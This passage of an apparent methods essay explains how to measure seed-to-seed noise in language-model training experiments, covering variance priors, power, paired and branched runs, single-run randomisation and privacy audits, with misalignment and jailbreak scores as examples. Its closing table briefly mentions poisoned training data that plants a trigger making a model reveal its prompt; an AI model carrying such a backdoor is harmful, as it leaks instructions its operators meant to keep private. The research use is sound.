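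Suppose a lab scores three baselines on many benchmarks, the typical seed SD is 2 points, and d₀ is 4. If the three runs happened to agree closely on one benchmark (s = 0.5), its shrunken SD is 1.7. The gap a new run needs there rises from 2.5 to 4.7 points, which removes many false alarms. On a benchmark with s = 6, the gap needed falls from 30 to 11 points.

That second adjustment is dangerous if the benchmark really is noisier than the rest. In Ginjala and colleagues' study, six training runs had error rates within 0.04 points of each other on clean recordings like those in the training data, but differed by 8.57 points on a more varied collection. Shrinking the second variance towards the first would make chance differences look like effects. A safety score among a dozen capability benchmarks could likewise be noisier than the others. Because all the outcomes come from the same few runs,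 one failed run can damage many scores together, and if no run happened to fail, every outcome will look steadier than it is.

### Checkpoints and smaller models as stand-ins

Checkpoints from a single run require no extra training. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether variation between checkpoints can replace variation between seeds. They trained 20 models with 1 billion weights each, ten differing in their starting weights and ten in their data order. Across many benchmarks, those that fluctuated more between the last checkpoints of a run also varied more between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order.

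This is strong evidence that checkpoints can show which benchmarks are noisy, but weaker evidence of how noisy they are, because two quantities can be highly correlated even when one is always several times the other. Heineman and colleagues also averaged the final checkpoints of each run before comparing seeds, so their seed variation leaves out the step-to-step noise that a single final score contains. A researcher would need repeated runs for at least one outcome to convert checkpoint variation into σ in points.

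The estimate also needs many checkpoints. In one training run of a model with 7 billion weights, the SD from 20 checkpoints was usually within 20% of the SD from 30 for 34 of 39 benchmark scores. For the exam benchmark MMLU, it was that close only 54% of the time, and the SD from 5 or 10 checkpoints never was. The method fails on a two-peaked outcome if the run settled in one cluster early, because its late checkpoints would then all fall in that cluster. Nobody has run the same comparison for misalignment scores.

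Seed variance measured on a smaller or different model can also be a misleading substitute. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) fine-tuned two small models on leaked benchmark questions, using ten seeds per condition, and measured how much better each model did on the public wording than on rewritten versions. Without leaked questions, the seed SD of this advantage was 6.1 points for one model and 1.6 for the other. Leaking raised the advantage by 4.3 points in the noisier model (p = 0.14) and by 2.0 points in the steadier one (p = 0.010). The 4.3-point effect was 1.6 standard errors from zero, but it would have been about seven with the steadier model's variance. Opoku and Banahene rightly call the noisier model's result underpowered.

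The amount of training data can also affect the spread. Ginjala and colleagues found that the seed SD on their main measure rose by a factor of 1.37 when they went from 100 to 460 hours of speech, and that seed effects shrank again at 960 hours of more varied speech. They conclude that each setting needs its own estimate.

A standard deviation (SD) borrowed from another study should at least reflect the part of training that differs between the arms. Chang and colleagues found an SD of 3.44 points for jailbreak vulnerability, which combines 2.7 points from the pretraining run and 2.1 from the post-training seed. A comparison of two post-training methods on one base model should use the 2.1-point SD. The borrowed SD must also be for the same outcome, since the same models had an SD of 4.51 points for refusals of harmless prompts.

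### A prior on the seed SD

Bayesian statistics lets a researcher borrow a figure for σ without treating it as exact. The researcher describes what is known about σ before the experiment as a probability distribution, called a prior, and then updates it with the new runs. A convenient prior for σ² is the scaled inverse chi-squared distribution, which has a typical value s₀² and a weight d₀, and acts like d₀ extra degrees of freedom from earlier runs. The updated variance follows Smyth's formula, except that s₀ and d₀ now come from earlier studies and judgement, not from the experiment's other outcomes.

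In the data-filter example, suppose the lab considers Chang and colleagues' 3.44 points roughly relevant and gives it a weight of 4. Combining it with the lab's own s of 3 from three baselines gives an SD of 3.3 on 6 degrees of freedom. The p-value for the 9-point gap then falls from 0.12 to 0.06. If the lab also treats all effect sizes as equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the filter lowers misalignment rises from 94% to 97%.

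The estimated SD hardly changed, so the gain comes almost entirely from greater confidence in that estimate. The lab has in effect claimed to have seen more runs than it trained. If the prior's typical value is too low or its weight too high, the analysis will be overconfident, and three new runs cannot correct that. A careful paper would report the result under several priors, including one with little weight. This prior also assumes normally distributed outcomes, so it doesn't help when the distribution has two peaks.

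### Working backwards from a single-run gap

A reader of a published comparison with one run per arm usually has no estimate of σ at all, but can still calculate how large σ would have to be to explain the result away. Since two single runs must differ by 2.77 seed SDs, the gap stops being significant when

σ = gap / 2.77

For the 36-, 14- and 6-point effects that Tice and colleagues found, the limits on the seed SD were 13, 5 and 2.2 points. The reader then has to judge whether a seed SD of that size is believable, which is easier to argue about than a p-value based on the wrong unit.

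The limit covers all chance variation in a score, including variation from the choice of test questions. With 2,671 questions, that choice contributes a standard deviation of roughly 1 point to each of Tice and colleagues' scores, if the questions are independent and the analysis ignores pairing. Excluding this variation lowers the limit for the smallest effect from 2.2 to about 1.9 points and hardly changes the other two limits.

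All three effects also depend on the same baseline run. If that run was unusually misaligned by chance, both falls are overestimated and the rise is underestimated. Comparing the two models with added documents avoids this problem. They scored 51% and 9%, and this 42-point gap stays significant up to a seed SD of 15 points.

A prior on σ can replace a yes-or-no judgement about it. If σ were known to be exactly 3.44 points, a gap of 9.5 points would be enough. A prior with a typical value of 3.44 and a weight of 4 raises the required gap to 13.5 points, which the 14-point effect of filtering just exceeds. With a weight of 2, the required gap is 21 points, and the effect of filtering is too small. The evidence for filtering therefore depends on how far a figure for jailbreaks applies to these questions. The 36-point effect is above all three thresholds, while the 6-point effect is below them.

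Two more baseline runs, at about 40,000 H100-hours, would replace the guessed σ with an estimate. If the three baselines averaged near 45%, the largest effect would be significant with an SD below 7.2 points, the filtering effect with an SD below 2.8, and the smallest effect with an SD below 1.2. If σ really is 3.44, three runs would give an SD below 2.8 only about half the time.

### Power and the minimum detectable effect

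When the standard error (SE) of the difference is known, a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power has

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.80 × SE

The 1.96 sets the significance threshold, and the 0.84 adds enough margin that a true effect equal to the minimum detectable effect gives a result below the threshold only one time in five. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) warns against reading the minimum detectable effect as a significance threshold. An observed gap becomes significant at 70% of the minimum detectable effect, and a true effect of that smaller size will be detected half the time.

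With n runs in one arm and m in the other, SE is σ × √(1/n + 1/m). When the same runs also have to supply the estimate of σ, the multiplier is larger than 2.80. These values are for two-sided t-tests with normal outcomes and equal spread:

| Design | Minimum detectable effect, in true seed SDs | In points, if σ = 3.44 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 3 | 6.5 | 22.5 |
| 1 against 10 | 3.3 | 11.3 |
| 3 against 3 | 3.1 | 10.6 |
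| 5 against 5 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| 10 against 10 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| 20 against 20 | 0.9 | 3.1 |

The reliability of a published figure depends on its unit of analysis. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors with three seeds per arm, reports a minimum detectable effect of 0.9 points when it pools scores for individual videos, 1.5 points when it treats the seed as the unit, and 1.7 points when it uses a model that includes both levels. The paper uses the larger figures to interpret its null results, which is the right choice for a claim about training.

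They are also only as accurate as the estimate of σ. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reports a minimum detectable effect of about 0.03 and bases no claim on a smaller difference. This is good practice, but the run-to-run part of that figure is estimated from two control seeds. With two runs, the 95% interval for σ is 0.45 to 32 times the estimate, so the real minimum could be much higher.

Ginjala and colleagues turned their measured spread into a seed budget. They fine-tuned a speech recognition model with six seeds and compared its error rates for different groups of speakers, using the highest group's rate divided by the lowest group's. The table gives the seeds per configuration needed for 80% power:

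| Groups compared | Seed SD of the ratio | Seeds to detect a change of 0.5 | Seeds to detect a change of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.193 | 3 | 1 |
| Ethnicity | 0.278 | 5 | 2 |
| Accent | 1.219 | 94 | 24 |

More test data would not have reduced the seed SD on the accent test much. When Ginjala and colleagues expanded that test from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the uncertainty from the choice of recordings became nine times smaller, but the seed SD barely changed.

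The smallest seed counts in the table are too low because the formula treats σ as known. A t-test that estimates σ from the same runs needs 4 seeds instead of 3 for the smaller gender effect, 6 instead of 5 for the smaller ethnicity effect, and 3 wherever the table gives 1 or 2. The largest count, 94, is very uncertain because the required number grows with σ², and six runs estimate σ so imprecisely that the true requirement could be anything from about 37 to 565. Ginjala and colleagues say their entries are accurate only to an order of magnitude, and that 94 means "more than anyone will train".

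The same number of seeds can be enough for one comparison but too few for another. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) studied ways of scoring the individual steps that an AI agent takes in simulated household tasks, and included a training comparison with three seeds. Its minimum detectable effects ranged from 7.8 to 36.4 percentage points for one-sided tests on seed-matched pairs, before correction for multiple comparisons. In the noisiest comparison, a 30-point increase in the success rate could easily have gone undetected.

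### Showing that an effect is small

To support a claim of no effect, a researcher chooses in advance the largest effect too small to matter, called the margin, and tests whether the true effect lies within that margin in either direction. The usual equivalence test uses two one-sided tests, one to reject effects above the upper margin and one to reject effects below the lower margin. If each test uses the 5% level, both reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies within the margins.

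In Hoque and Hossain's six fresh runs, the extra training examples raised the average error by 0.07 points, with a 90% t interval from −0.34 to +0.47. The test would support equivalence within 0.5 points but not within 0.4, so anyone who chose the margin after seeing the interval could get either answer.

Showing equivalence within a narrow margin takes many runs. If the true effect is zero and σ is 3.44 points, showing equivalence within 3 points with 80% power takes about 24 runs per arm. A margin of 5 points takes about 9. With very few runs, the test may be unable to show equivalence whatever the averages are. Zhang planned a margin of 3 points either way. If the most sensitive comparison had 80% power to detect 7.8 points, the differences between its matched runs had an SD of about 3.4 points. A 90% interval from three pairs would then extend 5.7 points to each side, too wide for the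 margin even if the observed effect were zero.

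## Pairing runs and branching from a shared checkpoint

Experimenters often make a comparison more sensitive by matching the units they compare. A trial of a hand cream, for example, might treat one of each volunteer's hands and not the other. In a training study, the researcher pairs a baseline run with an intervention run that has the same starting weights and data order, then analyses the difference within each pair. This reduces noise only if the two runs' final results still share some random variation, which they often don't.

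### The variance of a paired difference

Suppose both arms have seed SD σ, and ρ is the correlation between the two scores in a pair. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which here is ρσ²:

Var(difference) = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

The average difference over n pairs has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. With ρ = 0, this is the same as for unmatched runs. With ρ = 0.9, it is a tenth as large, so ten pairs give the same precision as a hundred unmatched runs per arm. If ρ is negative, pairing gives a less precise estimate than not pairing.

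Pairing also costs degrees of freedom, because n pairs give only n differences. The paired t-test is

t = d̄ / (s_d / √n)

where d̄ is the average difference and s_d is the standard deviation of the differences. It has n − 1 degrees of freedom, half as many as the unpaired test. The table gives the minimum detectable effect in seed SDs, for two-sided tests at the 5% level with 80% power:

| Runs per arm | Unpaired | Paired, ρ = 0 | Paired, ρ = 0.5 | Paired, ρ = 0.9 | Pairing helps if ρ is above |
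|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.12 |

If a shared seed produces no correlation, pairing loses little power with ten pairs but raises the minimum detectable effect by half with three. Pairing so few runs also limits the sign-flip test, whose two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.25 with three pairs, while a permutation test on three unmatched runs per arm can reach 0.10.

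A researcher whose runs share seeds can still use the unpaired t-test, which assumes zero correlation between the paired scores. Sellam and colleagues point out that this assumption is conservative unless the true correlation is negative. But the researcher has to choose between the paired and unpaired tests before seeing the scores, because running both and reporting the smaller p-value produces extra false positives.

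In some systems the correlation is very high. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, trained simulated governments to set taxes in a model economy, with and without a universal basic income, using 22 shared seeds. The correlations between matched outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one setting, basic income lowered an index of wealth inequality by 0.039, with a paired 95% interval from −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same runs as unmatched gave an interval from −0.097 to 0.018. Sharma suggests that each seed leads learning towards one of a few tax regimes, and that basic income only adjusts the policy within that regime. I would not expect correlations this high between language models, because the seed also sets the simulated economy's starting conditions and random events, which have no equivalent in text prediction.

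In *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, which is closer to the usual case, Basavaraj and Kumar (2026) trained 24 small language models for $15.58 in total, using eight seeds in each of three arms. Within each seed, all three arms started from the same weights and trained on the same text in the same order. A small change to the attention mechanism lowered the loss by only 0.0029 nats (the usual unit of loss), with p = 0.0023. The paired differences had an SD of about 0.002 nats. The paper doesn't report how much the losses varied between seeds, so it is unclear how much of this precision came from pairing. It also gives a minimum detectable effect of 0.0018 nats, using the formula 2.9 × s_d/√n. With eight pairs, the multiplier should be about 3.3, which gives 0.0020 nats.

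### Why the same seed can produce a different model

A seed fixes the software's random choices, but it doesn't fix the order in which a GPU adds numbers. That order can change the total because computers round. On a machine that kept three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right would give 100, because rounding would remove each 0.4. Adding the two small numbers first would give 101. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel and may combine them in a different order each time. Different GPU models also divide the work differently, as *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains, so settings that force a fixed order on one GPU model don't make its results match those of another.

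These tiny differences can grow. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it, altered one copy slightly, and continued training both with identical randomness. Altering a single weight early in training reliably sent the copies to different solutions, while the same alteration later did not. One measure of this difference was the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises along a straight line between the two sets of final weights.

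The variation that remains with a fixed seed depends on the setup. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, Morin and Willetts (2020) found that the test accuracy of image classifiers had an SD of 0.02 with fixed seeds and 0.027 with different seeds. The implied correlation between runs with the same seed is 1 − (0.02/0.027)² = 0.45, which is enough for pairing to help with five pairs but not with three. In *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), a study of language models with one-bit weights, reruns of one seeded configuration differed by up to about 0.02 nats, seven times the effect that Basavaraj and Kumar detected.

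Chang and colleagues ran the most direct test for a safety outcome. They pretrained a model with 1 billion weights twice more from the seed of an existing model, starting from bit-identical weights and using the same data order. Each rerun took about 745 hours on an H200, a newer Nvidia chip than the H100. They then gave all the models the same safety post-training, with four post-training seeds each, and correlated jailbreak vulnerability prompt by prompt:

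| What two models have in common | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.985 |
| The same pretraining seed, but separate runs | 0.844 |
| The same pretraining data, but different seeds | 0.814 |

Reusing the seed closed only 18% of the gap between the bottom row and the top row. Sharing just the starting weights or just the data order made no detectable difference.

In a short test, the weights of runs with the same seed on the same machine differed by only a few parts per million after one step. By the end of a full rerun, its weights were 94% as far from the original run's as those of a model trained with a different seed. The reruns' loss on held-out text also differed from the original runs' average by about as much as the original runs' own losses did.

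These correlations are between two models' results across thousands of prompts, whereas the ρ in the variance formula is the correlation between two models' overall scores across many pairs of runs. Chang and colleagues also repeated only one seed. Still, the results give little reason to expect a shared pretraining seed to cancel much of the noise in a safety score.

Forcing deterministic arithmetic removes the rounding differences between paired runs, but it doesn't guarantee that their results will be correlated. The intervention also disturbs training, and that disturbance can grow just as rounding differences do.

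### One changed row in 32 pretraining runs

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, made training fully deterministic to follow the effect of a very small intervention. They pretrained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million weights each, using eight seeds in each of four conditions. In three of the conditions, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the batch at step 200 of 9,536. The new row contained a 194-token passage, either a true account of Jimmie Nicol, a stand-in drummer for the Beatles, a similar account of an invented Beatles pianist, or random characters. The fourth condition, the twin, kept the original text.

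Up to step 199, the four models with a given seed were bit-for-bit identical, even across two machines, so every later difference between them came from the changed row.

To see whether the models had learned a passage, Speck and Shepard measured how much better the models that had seen it could predict it than models with the same seed that had seen the other passage. This gave eight paired differences for each passage:

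| Passage | Advantage 50 steps later | Advantage at the end | Minimum detectable effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented pianist | 0.039 nats (p < 0.0001) | 0.010 nats (p = 0.25) | 0.025 nats |
| Real drummer | 0.044 nats (p < 0.0001) | −0.009 nats (p = 0.71) | 0.079 nats |

Fifty steps after the change, the advantage was present in all eight seeds for both passages. By the end it was no longer detectable for either. The 95% intervals for the final advantage, calculated here from the reported figures, are −0.009 to 0.028 nats for the pianist and −0.067 to 0.048 for the drummer. The pianist's interval excludes the original 0.039, which is good evidence that the effect faded. The drummer's interval includes the original 0.044, so that result could reflect either forgetting or a noisy measurement.

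The noise grew because the matched runs drifted apart. Between the two measurements, the SD of the paired differences rose from about 0.009 to 0.022 nats for the pianist and from 0.011 to 0.069 for the drummer.

The preregistered outcome was the loss barrier between each finished model and its twin. It was 0.0068 higher for the invented passage than for the true one (p = 0.51), with a minimum detectable effect of 0.032. Pairing by seed hardly helped here. The barriers had SDs of 0.0161 and 0.0236 in the two conditions, so without any correlation their differences would have had an SD of

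√(0.0161² + 0.0236²) = 0.0286

and the observed SD was 0.0277. This implies a ρ of about 0.07. Speck and Shepard conclude that pairing recovers essentially no variance on this measure, but eight pairs leave a 95% interval for ρ of roughly −0.7 to 0.7, so a useful correlation is still possible.

The matched models remained close to one another, however. The barrier between a changed model and its twin averaged 0.15, compared with 4.93 between twins with different seeds. Two runs can have a low barrier between them even when their small remaining differences are mostly unshared noise.

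### Choosing when to measure

Speck and Shepard would have found no sign that the models learned from the passages if they had measured only at the end, and they might have concluded that one row of text leaves a lasting trace if they had measured only at step 249. The right time to measure depends on the claim. Researchers need to measure early to support a claim about what a model picks up from a document, and they can then stop the runs and save most of the compute. If the claim is about the assistant that people will use, they need to measure after post-training, however clear the effect was at the end of midtraining.

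Researchers can also measure too early. At step 200, the training loss differed between the two passages with p = 0.000002, but the models still had identical weights, so the test showed only that the passages were different texts. Speck and Shepard note this and draw no conclusion about learning from the result.

The control condition needs as much thought as the timing. At the end of training, one group of changed models differed from their unchanged twins by 0.052 nats on a passage they had never seen (p = 0.013 after correction for nine tests). Speck and Shepard attribute this to drift common to all the models with a changed row. Their main analysis therefore compared two arms that both had a row replaced, which cancels such drift. A study of added alignment documents can similarly give the baseline arm the same amount of neutral text.

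### Branching

Branching means starting several runs from one saved intermediate model. To test a change to midtraining or post-training, a researcher can save a checkpoint just before that stage and start every run in both arms from it. All the runs then share the same random effects from pretraining, which a shared seed does not guarantee.

Branching also takes much less compute. Post-training took Chang and colleagues about 30 H200-hours per model. By their figures, ten complete runs per arm would take about 15,500 H200-hours, while ten branches per arm from one newly pretrained checkpoint would take about 1,350. If somebody else has already published the checkpoint, the total falls to 600.

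Branches from a pretrained model also tend to stay closer together. Kwok and colleagues found pretrained networks orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones, although stability varied greatly between tasks and longer pretraining sometimes reduced it. Branches can still diverge even when they share a base model, seed and settings, as two post-training runs did in Chang and colleagues' tests, where their losses differed from the third step. Reusing post-training seeds across arms is therefore harmless but may add little to the benefit of sharing a checkpoint.

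Besides the weights, a checkpoint contains the optimiser's running averages of recent gradients (the directions in which training has been pushing the weights). A new branch can either inherit these averages or start without them, and *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) recommends reporting which was done. Both arms need the same treatment, because otherwise the difference between them includes the effect of the reset.

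If every run branches from one checkpoint, the experiment estimates only the intervention's effect on that checkpoint. A checkpoint from another pretraining run might respond more or less strongly, and extra branches from the first one cannot measure that variation. OpenAI's midtraining comparison had one base model and one branch per arm, so it could not measure this variation or the noise between branches.

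Repeating only post-training also makes finished models look more alike than they are. In Chang and colleagues' jailbreak data, where the pretraining run accounted for 32% of the variance and the post-training seed for 19%, branches from one checkpoint show only

√(19 / (32 + 19)) = 0.61

of the full seed SD, or 2.1 points instead of 3.44. The factor is approximate, since both shares have wide intervals.

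The mistake is most serious when the intervention is in pretraining. Suppose a team pretrains one model on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, then post-trains each with ten seeds. If it treats the 20 finished models as independent, it calculates a standard error of 2.1 × √(2/10) = 0.9 points. But the luck of each pretraining run adds an SD of 2.7 points that post-training seeds cannot average out, so the actual standard error is

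√(2 × 2.7² + 2 × 2.1²/10) = 3.9 points

A useless filter would then look significant about 60% of the time. This is pseudoreplication again, with finished models in place of prompts.

### Two or three checkpoints with branches on each

When the intervention is in post-training, a team can widen its claim by repeating the comparison on several pretraining runs. Suppose it has C checkpoints and trains r branches per arm on each. The average difference between arms then has variance

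(σ_g² + 2σ_p²/r) / C

where σ_p is the SD between post-training seeds and σ_g is how much the true effect of the intervention varies from one checkpoint to another. More branches shrink only the σ_p term. More checkpoints shrink both.

Sellam and colleagues used this design with 25 checkpoints. After 2 million steps of ordinary pretraining, they trained each BERT model for another 50,000 steps on the pronoun-swapped text, so each branch needed about 2.5% as many steps as a new model. They then trained five classifiers on top of every model and averaged their results before comparing each branch with the checkpoint it started from. Gender bias fell for most of the checkpoints.

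Few teams have 25 checkpoints, but the same analysis works with three. In this invented example, a lab tests a new post-training method with two branches per arm on each checkpoint, and records the percentage of misaligned answers:

| Checkpoint | Standard method | New method | Difference between averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24, 20 | 17, 15 | −6 |
| B | 15, 17 | 13, 11 | −4 |
| C | 29, 27 | 19, 21 | −8 |

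The lab averages the branches in each cell, takes the difference within each checkpoint, and runs a paired t-test on the three differences. They average −6 points with an SD of 2, so the standard error is 2/√3 = 1.15. With 2 degrees of freedom, the 95% interval runs from −11.0 to −1.0 (p = 0.035). This supports a claim about pretraining runs of this kind in general, provided the effect is roughly normally distributed across them. A sign-flip test avoids that assumption but cannot reach significance with three pairs.

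For a claim about only these three checkpoints, the lab can use the spread between branches within each cell instead. That gives a standard error of 1.0 with 6 degrees of freedom and an interval from −8.4 to −3.6. The interval is narrower because it leaves out any variation in the effect across checkpoints.

Ignoring the checkpoints and comparing six runs with six would give p = 0.054, because differences between checkpoints, which have nothing to do with the new method, would obscure part of the effect.

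With only two checkpoints, the paired t-test has 1 degree of freedom and a cut-off of 12.7. Using A and B alone, the interval would run from −17.7 to +7.7 points, so the lab could make a formal claim only about those two models. A second checkpoint is still useful, because if the effect reversed on it, the lab would know that the first result doesn't generalise. The lab may not need to do another pretraining run to get one, since public collections such as DataDecide already include repeated runs.

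## Randomising inside a single training run

Pairing and branching get more information out of each run, but the intervention still applies to a whole run. When the question is about something much smaller, such as what a model learns from one document, a researcher can randomise individual documents instead. A single run then contains hundreds or thousands of experimental units.

### Documents as units

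Suppose a lab writes 1,000 fictional biographies, picks 500 at random, adds those to the training data and trains one model. It then measures the model's loss on all 1,000. In this invented example, the average loss is 2.80 on the included biographies and 2.95 on the excluded ones. For biography i,

lossᵢ = run effect + difficultyᵢ + τ × includedᵢ + noise

where includedᵢ is 1 or 0. The run effect is the same for every biography, so it cancels when the lab subtracts one average from the other. Some biographies are easier to predict than others, but random selection spreads them evenly over the two groups, apart from chance. If losses have an SD of 0.5 within each group, the difference has a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/500) = 0.032, and the gap of 0.15 is 4.7 times that.

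Counting 500 units per group is not pseudoreplication here, because the lab randomly assigned the treatment to individual biographies. However, τ is only the average effect of inclusion in this run, and a model from another run might memorise more or less. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that the design also gives no estimate for any single document, because it works by averaging.

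Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, used this design in pretraining, with models of 1 and 8 billion weights. They planted book passages, biographies, chats and test questions, and chose at random whether each text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times (with fewer levels for small datasets). The copies together made up 0.08% of the smaller training corpus. They also deleted 7,540 ordinary documents that matched a planted text, so that texts assigned zero copies were absent from the corpus. One run can therefore show how memorisation rises with the number of copies. They also found that models memorise the same text less when the rest of the corpus is larger, but this finding comes from comparing separate models, so chance differences between runs matter again.

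### A planted string and 999 alternatives

One planted item can be enough if the researcher draws it at random from a known list. Suppose the researcher generates 1,000 random strings in the same format, draws one, puts it in the training data, and trains the model. Afterwards the researcher ranks all 1,000 strings by the model's loss. If the planted string had no effect, the model would have been the same whichever string the researcher had drawn, so the drawn string was equally likely to take any rank. Ties aside, the p-value is

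p = (rank of the planted string) / (number of candidates)

and a string that ranks first gives p = 0.001. This is the rank formula for one run against m baselines, with 999 undrawn strings in place of 999 baseline runs.

Random differences between training runs don't affect the test's validity. This model may happen to predict one of the strings unusually well, but the researcher had only a one in 1,000 chance of drawing that string.

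Planting several strings adds power. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a version with many small sets of candidates. Training uses one randomly chosen member of each set, and an auditor guesses which one. With 20 sets of ten, an auditor guessing at random would get two right on average. Six correct guesses would give p = 0.011.

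### Why membership inference lacks a null sample

Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. Authors and publishers who suspect that a company trained on their work would like to use it as proof. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that it cannot prove this for ordinary texts. The null hypothesis is that the company trained its model without the text, so the false positive rate is a probability over models trained that way. An outsider can't estimate this rate, because they don't know the rest of the training data and couldn't afford to train such models anyway.

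Researchers have tried to substitute other texts for the missing models. The simplest choice is text published after the company collected its data, which the model cannot have been trained on. But later articles mention later events, so a model may predict them less accurately than the disputed article even if it was trained on neither. Choosing texts from just before and just after the cut-off date reduces this problem but limits the test to texts from around that date. The test may also have no power, because the company could have collected that source a year earlier, in which case neither group of texts was in the training data.

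Even perfectly matched texts would not give the false positive rate that the accuser needs. Zhang and colleagues imagine a text on which half of the models trained without it have a loss of 0 and the other half have a loss of 1. All of these models have a loss of 1 on every comparison text. If the company did not train on the text, a test that accuses it whenever the loss is below 0.5 would be wrong half the time, yet the error rate estimated from the comparison texts would be zero. This is the same mistake as using variation between prompts in place of variation between runs.

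An author could instead compare the published text with unpublished drafts. But drafts usually differ in quality from the final version, and other people write about a text once it is published. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A model that was never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because it was trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopaedia articles about him.

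A randomly drawn string solves both problems. A publisher could hide a random code in the HTML of an article, where web crawlers will collect it but no reader will quote it. The draw is then independent of the rest of the training data, so the rank test is valid even if the publisher doesn't know how the company trained its model. A nine-digit code has a billion possible values, so the p-value can be extremely small, and the publisher can estimate the code's rank from a random sample of the alternatives.

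The test may still miss use of the article, because the company might strip out hidden text or the model might not memorise a string that appears once in its training data. A high p-value is therefore weak evidence that the company did not use the article.

### Auditing privacy with one run

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the outcome of training. A training procedure has this property, with parameters ε and δ, if for any two datasets that differ in one person's data and any set S of possible models,

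P(model in S, first dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(model in S, second dataset) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Proofs give an upper limit on ε, while audits estimate a lower limit by experiment. An audit can reveal that the proof is too pessimistic or that the software is faulty. Traditional audits require training hundreds of models, some with a particular example and some without it.

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, replaced those models with many examples in one run. The auditor prepares m special examples, called canaries, and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it. After training, the auditor scores every canary, for example by the model's loss on it, guesses that the canaries the model knows best were in the data and that those it knows least were not, and makes no guess about the rest. If δ is zero, differential privacy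 limits the chance of a correct guess to

e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

which is 50% when ε is 0 and 98% when ε is 4. The guesses all depend on the same model, so they are not independent. Steinke and colleagues proved that the auditor may nevertheless treat r guesses as r independent trials with that success rate, because no private procedure can do worse than that.

Suppose the auditor gets 80 out of 100 guesses right. The one-sided 95% lower limit for the success rate is 72.3%, so ε is at least ln(0.723/0.277) = 0.96. Steinke and colleagues tested an image classifier for which the proof guaranteed an ε of at most 4, and found that ε was at least 1.8. The canaries reduced accuracy by less than 5%.

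Auditors who cannot control the training data cannot randomise which texts it includes. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) likens one-run audits to randomised controlled trials. Its own method needs no new run, but must correct for differences between the texts that were in the training data and those that were not.

### Interference

Interference occurs when treating one unit changes the outcome of another. It is hard to avoid in a single run because all the documents shape the same weights. König and colleagues consider it a central threat to single-run designs, and note that the literature has discussed it much less than exchangeability.

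In the biography example, training on the 500 included biographies might teach the model how biographies are written and so lower its loss on all 1,000 by 0.30. Memorisation might lower the loss on the included ones by a further 0.15. The total effect on an included biography would then be 0.45, but the comparison within the run would show only 0.15, because the loss on the excluded biographies also fell. That loss is therefore no longer an estimate of what the model's loss would have been without the intervention.

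Interference can also completely hide information about individual items. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) gives the example of an algorithm that reads a list of ones and zeros and reports only whether the number of ones is odd. Anyone who knows all the entries but one can work out the last, so the algorithm provides no privacy. A one-run auditor, who knows none of the entries, can guess each one correctly only half the time. The paper shows that one-run audits find the true ε only for procedures whose worst leaks occur often enough and expose items one at a time. A procedure that usually leaks nothing but occasionally leaks everything will probably pass a one-run audit too, just as a single run will probably miss a rare bad cluster of outcomes.

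Interference is worst between similar items. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, work out the case of ordinary least-squares regression. Adding a first canary with features x₁ changes the loss on a second canary with features x₂ by

γ × x₁ᵀK⁻¹x₂

where K = XᵀX comes from the rest of the training data and γ is a number that depends on the two canaries. The change is zero when the two are orthogonal in this sense, roughly meaning that they point in unrelated directions. Dagréou and colleagues therefore choose canaries that are easy to detect and unrelated to one another, and this improved detection in tests on small image classifiers. Experimenters face a trade-off here, since similar documents reduce the noise from differences in difficulty but interfere more.

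None of this produces false positives when no planted item affects the model, because the coin flips are then unrelated to the model. But this can produce false positives when several experiments share a run and one changes the outcome of another.

### Ten experiments in one pretraining run

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, tested how far such sharing can go. They retrained an open language model with 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion tokens and carried out ten experiments during the run, which together changed 1.8% of the tokens. The run took 15 days on eight H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours, so ten separate runs would have taken 28,800. They repeated this at three other model sizes, up to 2.7 billion weights.

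Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies, each of which had needed its own training:

| Earlier finding | Result in the shared run |
|---|---|
| Leaked benchmark answers raise scores more when repeated | About 1 point with 4 copies, 19 points with 144 |
| Models memorise secrets made of rare tokens best | Rare tokens again came first |
| Poisoned data can plant a trigger that makes a model reveal its prompt | The model revealed much more of its prompts when given the trigger |
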